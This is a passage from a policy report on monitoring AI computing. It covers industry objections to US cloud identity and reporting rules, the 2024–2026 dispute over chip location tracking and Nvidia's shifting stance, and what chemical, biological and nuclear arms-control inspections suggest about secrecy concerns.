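| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Checks on bloggers, VPN users and people storing photos | Customers' ownership; resellers' customer lists | $1 million or more for a small firm to set up | Customers move to foreign providers | No evidence that it would work | Withdraw the rule |
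| Voci (US Chamber) | Conflict with foreign privacy laws | Training and security practices | Heaviest for small firms | Losses in Europe; gains for Chinese rivals | Hackers give false names | Revise or rescind the 2021 order |
| SIIA | Conflict with privacy laws and data agreements | Training details | $2.5 billion a year | Customers move to foreign providers | Easy to evade | Separate the AI rules; fight abuse instead of checking identity |
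| ITIF | Scanned identity papers attract hackers | Trade secrets in foreign customers' computing | Manual checks in many languages | Customers avoid American clouds | Criminals adapt | Scrap both duties |
| NetChoice | Not raised | Not raised | "Hugely burdensome" | Customers move to foreign providers | Poorly targeted | Voluntary standards; checks on high-risk customers only |
| Consumer Choice Center | Main objection: Americans would have to identify themselves | Not raised | Official estimate leaves out wider economic harm | Expects Americans to leave instead | Police can already get warrants | Rewrite the rule |

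The rows are not fully independent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, SIIA and the Chamber also signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a letter from 11 associations. Those three and ITIF all rely on a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

Individual companies also filed comments. Microsoft objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and wanted providers to collect less data from their customers, according to Friedman (2024), *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. Amazon's cloud division raised concerns about security.

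The dispute over cost shows how much the estimates depended on what the rule covered. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the department expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, with each check taking 20 minutes and costing $39. The department's highest estimate of the number of firms was 1,837, so by its figures the checks would have cost the industry at most about $72 million a year. SIIA's estimate was about 35 times as large. It took the share of revenue that American banks spend on identifying customers, about 5%, and applied it to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion, though elsewhere in its filing it warned against easy comparisons between banks and cloud providers. The Coalition was similarly selective, using banks' costs to show that checks are expensive while denying that banks' experience shows they are useful.

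The Coalition had a better argument about numbers. A census category that matches the draft's definition more closely contains over 17,000 firms, and if every new website required a check, the figure of 1,000 accounts a year would be far too low for a large host.

NetChoice devoted one of the four sections of its comment to the danger of the government relying too much on Microsoft. Amazon and Google, which compete with Microsoft for government cloud contracts, were members of NetChoice. Such comments are advocacy, and an objection's place in a filing may reflect what the commenter thought would persuade officials.

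### What remains of the privacy objections in a narrower rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that a rule about foreigners would affect everyone. A provider had to verify only its foreign customers, but it could not know who was foreign without checking, and a violation could cost it $250,000. A cautious company would have asked for proof of identity even from people who wanted to start a blog or share family photographs. The Coalition was especially worried about people in repressive countries who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic and hide its origin, because as foreigners they would have had to identify themselves. The Consumer Choice Center objected on behalf of Americans and also raised a constitutional objection to handing records to the police without a judge's order.

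Nearly all of these objections to identity checks would disappear if the rule covered only large amounts of AI compute, because ordinary uses such as hosting a blog do not need 1,000 H100s. The Coalition's fallback position supports this reading. If the department insisted on identity checks, the Coalition wanted it to exempt services designed and priced for individuals and small businesses. The Coalition had different objections to the AI reports. It said that the draft did not define the models it covered and that providers could not see what their customers were training. It proposed letting providers rely on customers' own declarations, so that they would not have to inspect the training themselves.

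Part of the pressure for a broad definition came from outside the AI debate. Film studios have long wanted to know who runs pirate websites, and according to the Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that the definition should include domain registration, online advertising and payment processors.

Some of the privacy objections would also apply to a narrower rule. The report on a training run by a company renting 10,000 chips would still have included the names of the company's owners and staff and the date and time of each login. ITIF warned that hackers would target scans of identity papers. That warning applies to a file on 50 executives as well as to one on five million bloggers, though a leak of the smaller file would harm far fewer people.

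European privacy law also protects those executives. The Chamber's Voci and SIIA both feared for the Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court had struck down its predecessor because American law did not adequately protect Europeans' data. Individuals' privacy is at stake, but the two associations were mainly defending the transatlantic business that depends on the framework.

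The most durable legal objection rests on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars cloud providers from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless an exception applies. SIIA argued that the names, addresses and payment details in the training reports were such records, and that continuous logging of IP addresses would need a court order. The Chamber and the CCIA letter also asked how the reports could be lawful. Although the Act is a privacy law, it protects companies' records as well as individuals', so the objection would be just as strong against a rule that covered only the largest developers.

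The claim that identity checks would not work also depends heavily on how broad the rule is. Voci cites a finding that hackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. People who work that fast can open a small account with a stolen card and abandon it the same day. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that does not sell cloud services, also doubted that identity checks would work and considered programmes against abuse more promising in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024).

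Renting enough chips to train a leading model, by contrast, takes months, costs a great deal and usually involves a negotiated contract, so the provider has time to find out who the customer is. A determined government could still hide behind shell companies or, as ITIF points out, keep each run just below the threshold.

### What the firms would have accepted

The confidentiality objection was more specific than the privacy objection because it concerned the AI reports themselves. SIIA said that customers regard details of their models and training as "extremely sensitive and confidential" and would be unlikely to share them even with their cloud provider. This concern was reasonable because, as the associations read the draft, a foreign developer would have had to tell its provider, and through it the US government, how it protected its model weights and whether anyone had stolen them.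 The provider might also be a competitor, such as Google.

ITIF wrote that foreign users, including governments, do not want Washington to know why and how they use cloud services. This is the closest any of the six comments comes to raising state secrecy. The comments are weak evidence of how much states care about secrecy, because the commenters mostly represented American businesses and the information would have gone to their own government.

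The Chamber offered an alternative for the AI reports. Providers would report a foreign customer only if it:

- came from a country of concern;
- used a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, to train a model;
- did so within a limited period, such as three months;
- used advanced chips that were already under export controls.

The report would give the amount of computation and the type of equipment, and leave out training and security practices. SIIA likewise wanted criteria that a provider can normally observe, which it described as the amount of computing capacity and the type of infrastructure. Both asked for less detail. By the tests in the previous section, that suggests a real concern about secrecy. Their position also fits the view that firms can tolerate confidential reports of totals.

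However, the Chamber's members would have given up little under this offer. At 30% of peak speed, a customer would need about 43,000 H100s running continuously to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months. Few developers anywhere could afford that in 2024, and a rule limited to countries of concern would not have covered those in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. Limiting the rule to those countries would also have protected sales. In its letter, CCIA asked for the same limit, citing relationships with allies and partners who rely on American clouds.

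NetChoice objected to the reporting rules in principle. It wanted providers to report known or suspected malicious activity, and argued that the government should not treat legitimate AI development as suspect, however large the model, so a guarantee of confidentiality would not answer its objection. ITIF wanted the department to drop the AI reports altogether, out of concern for both secrecy and sales. It feared that foreign governments would cite the reporting duty as a reason to favour local providers, as France had done with an American law on access to data held abroad.

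The comments mention customers put off by slow paperwork and customers who distrust the US government, but contain no evidence of how many would leave for either reason. It is therefore unclear how much of the fear of losing foreign business was about secrecy.

### Developers' reports and the survey of miners

In September 2024 BIS proposed a second rule, under which developers and data-centre owners would report on themselves. It kept the Biden order's thresholds, covering American companies that had trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and those with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Each company would have notified BIS every quarter and then answered questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. BIS expected the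 rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

This proposal avoided most of the privacy problems of the first one. It did not require files on cloud customers or proof of identity from people with small websites. The information was commercially far more sensitive, but the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government broad powers over industry, would have covered it. The Act bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

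The department had already used the same law to demand reports from leading developers in early 2024, and no developer publicly challenged the demand in court. That suggests they could tolerate confidential reports to their own government, but the evidence is weak because several had made voluntary safety promises to the White House and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. The September proposal lost its basis when the Biden order was revoked, before BIS had issued a final rule.

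Cryptocurrency miners reacted very differently when asked for less revealing information. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers that earn digital currency by processing transactions. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, obtained emergency approval for a compulsory survey of their sites, power use and equipment. It estimated that miners might use between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

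On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade group sued, and a federal judge in Texas stopped the survey the next day. He found that the miners would probably suffer irreparable harm from the cost of complying, the threat of prosecution and the disclosure of proprietary information. On 1 March the EIA agreed to abandon the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received and invite public comments before trying again.

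Commercial confidentiality was only one of three harms at issue in the case, and personal privacy played no real part. The agency's weakest point was its use of an emergency process to skip public comment. The secrecy claim was also somewhat weaker than it appeared, because Riot already published monthly figures for investors on its machines' total speed and its earnings from power credits. Miners had another reason to be wary of government statistics, since the Biden administration had proposed a 30% tax on the electricity they used. How officials would use the figures may have worried them more than disclosure to competitors.

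The two cases differ in too many ways to show which burden matters most. But they do show that the sensitivity of information is a poor predictor of how strongly companies will resist reporting it. The government asked leading developers how they protected their weights, and they answered or at least did not sue. When it asked cryptocurrency miners about their electricity use, they got the survey stopped within weeks.

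### The remote-access rule of November 2026

After the Biden order was revoked, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, its main export rule on access to AI computing. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a National Law Review commentary on the announcement, concluded that no American export control would then restrict renting cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still use them in a data centre abroad.

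A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 can perform up to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

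That is much lower than the 2024 thresholds. At 30% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The Chamber's proposed threshold would have required more than 50 times as many chips. The new threshold is still far above what individuals can afford, since renting 760 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month at the October price. A data-centre operator has to find out where its customers have their headquarters and how much computing they use, but it does not have to identify bloggers. Chip tracking may help it show that it complies.

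The new rule also restricts what customers can do. The 2024 proposal required a report on a foreign developer's training run, after which the work could normally continue. Under the new rule, a data centre may lose the chips or the customer if BIS refuses a licence. A Chinese developer and the data centre that rents to it would both have reason to oppose that, even if the licence application revealed nothing of value. Objections to this rule will therefore be a less reliable guide to how much companies care about secrecy.

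BIS could put the rule into force before receiving comments because export controls are exempt from the usual procedure. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. In 2024 the 11 associations that sent the CCIA letter wanted AI reporting limited to countries of concern. The new rule applies only to companies from one such country, so if the associations oppose it too, they will need arguments other than the privacy of ordinary internet users or the trust of customers in allied countries.

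## What the dispute over chip location tracking shows

Since May 2025, members of the US Congress and the chip industry have argued over whether to require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks reveal less than any other kind of compute monitoring, so if secrecy were the industry's main concern, it should have found them the easiest to accept.

### How a chip shows where it is

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to tracking chips because GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The main alternative is to time a message between the chip and a landmark, which is a server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, then sends it back. The signature shows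 which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It has to travel there and back, so:

greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Radio and laser links are about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a cautious regulator would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much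 closer than the limit.

Precision depends on having a server nearby. Locating a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), the CAIS Action Fund's figure, requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Ruling out a location is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there could exclude a site across the border only if the chip answered within about 1.5 milliseconds. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that he expected no more than a country-level location (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). He thought even this would be a large gain for BIS, which could separate the chips that were probably where they should be from those worth investigating.

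The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET judged each method on accuracy, security and how easily a regulator could verify the result and repeat the check. It rated timed signals above video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Timed signals also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because a chip that doesn't respond may be smuggled, broken or switched off.

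CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The higher estimate of up to $12.5 million a year assumes 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. That may be more new servers than necessary, since Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100s ran on servers that Google already rents out. CSET is more worried about effectiveness, and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

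Timing a chip's reply shows where the chip is, but not what it is computing or who the customer is. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

The records can still become sensitive when combined. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* objects that tracking does not suit how companies deploy and move chips. CSET's remedy is to make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and to have a BIS-certified third party run the servers. That body would hold a record of where exported American AI chips are. The CAIS Action Fund defends tracking partly on the ground that the data would stay with companies, but CSET considers the most centralised arrangement the most reliable.

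### From the first bill to November 2026

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, announced in early May 2025 that he would propose a tracking law. Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Foster replied that much of the technology was already in the chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 15 May, eight House members from both parties introduced their version of the Chip Security Act (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). CSIS notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware, so individual privacy was barely at issue.

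In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked a House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to fully review feasibility and technical standards before legislating.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export limits. The regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. It also mentioned the American lawmakers' demands for tracking.

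Within a week, Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software of the kind it had accepted in that statement. Customers could choose to use it to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

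In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill despite the Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility, but the industry gained time. Foster's original plan gave the Commerce Department six months to write rules, while the committee's text gave it up to a year to require a tracking mechanism. Rehman assumes that pressure from the association led to the longer deadlines.

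By July 2026, senators planned to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the export provisions.

Nvidia's position then changed quickly. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 12 November, Foster said Nvidia had privately called tracking feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account is plausible because the CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

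US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, smuggled Nvidia chips to China.

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face House lawmakers, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, though the count includes other companies' chips.

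Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang also told the senators some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

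The tracking bill was almost certainly in the defence bill by then. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the Banking Committee's chairman had backed the chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed. But on 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on it.

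### Secrecy or self-interest

The requirement that Nvidia adopted in November exposes at least as much as the method it had declined to endorse.

| | Timed location check under the House bill | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Users of exported advanced AI chips | Neoclouds outside the US |
| What it collects | The chip's identity and rough location | The same, plus readings from the servers |
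| Who sees the results | Companies, which report suspected diversion to officials | Customers and Nvidia, with records available for BIS audits |
| What a customer can do | Comply with the law | Use the tool or risk losing supply |

Fleet Intelligence combines server readings with the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has advertised the tool as a way to follow power use and how hard chips are working. Someone with those figures for a whole data centre could estimate how much computing it had done, which the delay alone would not reveal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the location and identity records feed BIS audits, but does not say whether BIS would also receive usage readings.

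The exposure stayed the same or grew, but Nvidia's incentives changed considerably as tracking became a way to protect its sales. In the year to January 2025, China brought in $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's sales, so offending Chinese buyers could have been expensive. By December 2026, Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. The new remote-access rule had also made it harder to supply data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and senators were threatening to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

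At least one of Nvidia's partners sees it the same way. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers now faced another time-consuming layer of checks, but that he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for chips. He complained about the delay and about "an entire region" being treated as suspect, but did not mention secrecy.

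The industry also showed little interest in stronger confidentiality. The trade groups continued to oppose the bill despite its assurances about location data and kill switches. In public they mainly asked for more study and time, which would not make the records more secret.

One of their objections concerned sensitive sites. The trade groups pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and so cannot respond to a landmark server. The bill would let such sites use an on-site audit or a certificate from an American company that controls the chips instead. A foreign defence ministry running its own isolated data centre could not issue that certificate, so it might have to admit auditors.

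Nvidia has also fought measures that would not have exposed anyone's secrets. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his bill. Since Nvidia resists limits on sales just as hard as it resists tracking, it is probably trying to protect its sales in both cases.

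This evidence suggests that commercial and political interest, rather than secrecy, was the main influence on Nvidia. Huang offers a different explanation in his written testimony, saying that until recently he had not had a clear enough view of Nvidia's place in geopolitics or the methods China might use to obtain restricted chips. He may be sincere, but for a year and a half Nvidia did not require location checks, which were one of the best ways to find out whether chips were being smuggled.

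A more serious difficulty with drawing conclusions from Nvidia's behaviour is that the chips are mostly at its customers' sites, so the company could give way without exposing much of its own business. Its earlier resistance may have reflected customers' fears for their own secrets. Huang's remark about countries that might not accept the tool suggests he expects some refusals. The November requirement will not show how governments react, because it applies to companies that rent out chips, not to ministries that buy their own.

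The evidence also comes from one firm in the middle of a scandal, and a company whose chief executive is about to testify may accept conditions that it would otherwise fight. The report about partners in Southeast Asia predates Huang's resignation, which suggests that the scandal was not the only cause, but Congress was already considering the bill by then. Above all, a chip's location is far less valuable than a model's weights, so Nvidia's change of position gives little reason to think that OpenAI or DeepSeek would let an inspector examine a training run under enough political pressure.

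### What China objected to

The Chinese regulator's use of a personal information law in 2025 is weak evidence that it was defending individuals, because a timed reply contains no personal information. That law would matter only if a backdoor let someone read the data on a chip. The other two laws it cited fit the complaint better. The Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in network products, and the Data Security Law covers data whose exposure could harm the state. The regulator was concerned about remote shutdown as well as tracking.

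China had reasons for both fears. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Tracking built into the chip itself would be harder to find and remove than a device hidden in the packaging. With enough replies from such chips, a foreign agency could also estimate how many were in each Chinese city.

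Foster now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before the chip could connect. A Chinese buyer could reasonably see location tracking as the first step towards this kind of control.

Chinese officials also have commercial and strategic interests. Effective tracking would cut the supply of smuggled chips, and distrust of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In the weeks after the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that when the three American bills moved towards the defence package in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and of efforts to hobble Chinese companies. The complaint is only weak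 evidence that security had been a pretext, because the embassy was responding to all three bills, and only one concerns tracking. The other two restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

China's objection is harder to answer than Nvidia's was. Higher sales or a longer deadline can win over a chipmaker, but a U.S. promise to keep the data confidential would do little to reassure China, because the U.S. government is the observer it fears. In 2025 the Chinese regulator told Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting evidence. Nvidia could publish the tracking software for anyone to inspect, but that would not prove that the chip had no hidden function. To prove that, Nvidia might have to show Chinese experts the chip's design, which is one of the company's most valuable trade secrets.

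## What inspections under arms control treaties show

Rival governments have sometimes let foreign inspectors into chemical plants, uranium factories and missile bases, although the hosts had at least as much to protect there as Nvidia has in a chip design. Three of four attempts to arrange such visits led to inspections, and the fourth collapsed. Most relied on managed access, which lets the host cover or withhold sensitive items but still requires it to answer the inspector's question.

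| | What inspectors could see | Secrets at risk | Main protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plants, records and weapons depots | Companies' processes; military sites | Managed access, confidential reports | Inspections since 1997 |
| Biological weapons protocol | Laboratories and drug plants, under the draft | Drug companies' methods; biodefence work | Managed access, confidentiality rules | Collapse in 2001 |
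| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and related sites | Enrichment and fuel technology | Managed access; an exclusion for US national security | Stricter inspections in over 130 countries |
| US-Russian missile treaties | Missiles, bombers and submarines at their bases | Warhead design, layout of bases | Covers over warheads, a yearly quota | No inspections since 2020 |

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers ordinary industry as well as armies, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into medicines and pesticides. States declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. According to NACWC, which implements the convention in India, plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on a routine visit. The inspectors may then look around, ask questions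 and read records.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, including a military base. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may:

- remove papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
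- let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Nobody from the accusing state or the host state may serve on the inspection team.

Limiting the number of buildings inspectors may enter can keep much of a site private while still catching cheats. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and inspectors may pick 10. If forbidden work is hidden in one building, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the work occupies four buildings, their chance of choosing at least one is 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 70%, and they never enter the other 30 buildings. The same method would suit a search for a very large training run, because such a run needs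 many halls of computers at once.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts what inspectors pass on. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits reports to facts relevant to compliance and requires the OPCW, if necessary, to put those facts into a less sensitive form before sending them to other states. The draft superintelligence treaty forbids such filtering.

American chemical companies came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, although they had first expected to lose secrets under it. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto wrote that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 Fred Webber, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was satisfied with the protection. He testified at a Senate hearing, whose transcript the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, that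 protecting confidential business information had been the association's top priority, and that its members had helped draft the inspection procedures and had tried them out in real plants.

This is consistent with the original objection having been about secrecy, but the companies also had other reasons to support the convention. It restricts trade with countries that don't join, and Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million of American trade was at risk. He had earlier given that figure for exports alone, and Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, made him correct it. The industry also needed to repair its reputation after the Agent Orange scandal and the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The burden was narrow, since only about 200 American facilities had to both file reports and accept routine inspections.

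Not every company was satisfied. A witness from Dixie Chemical feared that a visitor could copy the company's process from the equipment's layout and operating temperature. A Commerce Department official promised to help the company negotiate an agreement on which parts of the plant inspectors could enter.

At the same hearing, Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a US government-sponsored mock inspection in which the team took samples outside a building where rocket propellant was made. Analysis of the samples revealed the ingredients and much of the manufacturing process, all of which was classified. Covering the equipment inside would not have prevented this. The Commerce official replied that the Defense Department had procedures to make sure the instruments showed inspectors only appropriate information, but Bailey thought an inspector could take samples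 secretly and analyse them elsewhere.

Congress addressed some of these fears in the law that implements the convention. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code bars the transfer of samples that inspectors collect in the United States to foreign laboratories. It also bars inspectors from examining pricing, research or personnel data unless the convention requires it. The president may deny a request to inspect any facility if the visit might threaten national security. This power goes further than the convention, which lets a host restrict access but, as *Governing dual-use technologies* notes (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), does not let it refuse a challenge inspection.

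The OPCW (2025) reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* that no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. By 2002, the United States had accused Iran of violations but had not requested an inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. An accuser may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

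The convention has been very successful at declared sites. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* reports that the OPCW completed the disarmament of all declared stockpiles in 2023. This record shows that companies and armies can tolerate inspections of what they declare, but it is much weaker evidence of whether managed access would satisfy both sides at a secret military site.

### The biological weapons protocol

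The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret programme until defectors exposed the work. In 1995 member states began to negotiate a protocol to strengthen the convention. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states at the talks supported the chairman's text as a basis for agreement. On 25 July the United States rejected the text, and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

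In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, objected that the draft protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, reported that Washington wanted alternatives that would not endanger its biodefence preparations, commercial information or export controls. Some states at the talks hoped the protocol would loosen the controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons that mostly Western governments coordinate through the Australia Group.

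Doubt that inspections would work was at least as prominent in the American decision as concern about proprietary information, the explanation Wasil and colleagues give. It also strengthened the secrecy objection, because a government has little reason to accept even a modest loss of secrecy if inspections would catch few cheats. Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Seachrist quotes a representative of PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, who said that most plants could get rid of the evidence within hours.

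*Industry's Role, Concerns and Interests* lists the loss of confidential information first among the drug companies' own concerns, followed by unwarranted damage to their reputations. Bailey had told the Senate that, after American visitors said a Russian pharmaceutical site looked like a weapons plant, Russian visitors toured an American drug company and announced on its doorstep that it was making biological weapons.

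PhRMA opposed routine visits but would have accepted surprise challenge inspections if the accuser first presented a substantial case. That would have meant far fewer inspections, though each might have been more intrusive. This preference is equally consistent with a fear of industrial espionage and a wish to avoid cost and disruption. CSIS (2004) describes groups of industry experts who disputed the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. CSIS also brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

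Protecting biodefence work may have been a bigger reason for the rejection than protecting trade secrets. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts. Officials regarded the work as defensive, but a foreign inspector might well have called it a violation.

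Better promises of confidentiality would probably not have saved the protocol. An earlier draft already required the future inspectorate to use the least intrusive methods and request only the data it needed, in nearly the same words as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The talks might have failed even without the American decision, because a few other states were refusing to agree until their demands were met. But the American decision was not inevitable. The introduction to Mahley's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), quotes James Leonard, a former ambassador, who thought even an imperfect protocol would improve American security.

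### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency's inspectors measure the material, check the layout of each site and keep it under surveillance.

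Commercial secrecy was an issue from the beginning. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass on their reactor technology, while companies in countries with nuclear weapons would escape inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities too, except those with "direct national security significance". The offer helped because American competitors would face the same inspections, though it did not make German or Japanese secrets any safer. An AI developer might likewise object less to monitoring if its foreign rivals had to accept it too.

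The early inspections concentrated on declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had come close to building a bomb using facilities it had never declared. Governments then agreed to much closer inspection under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. It requires states to report more and lets inspectors visit additional places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

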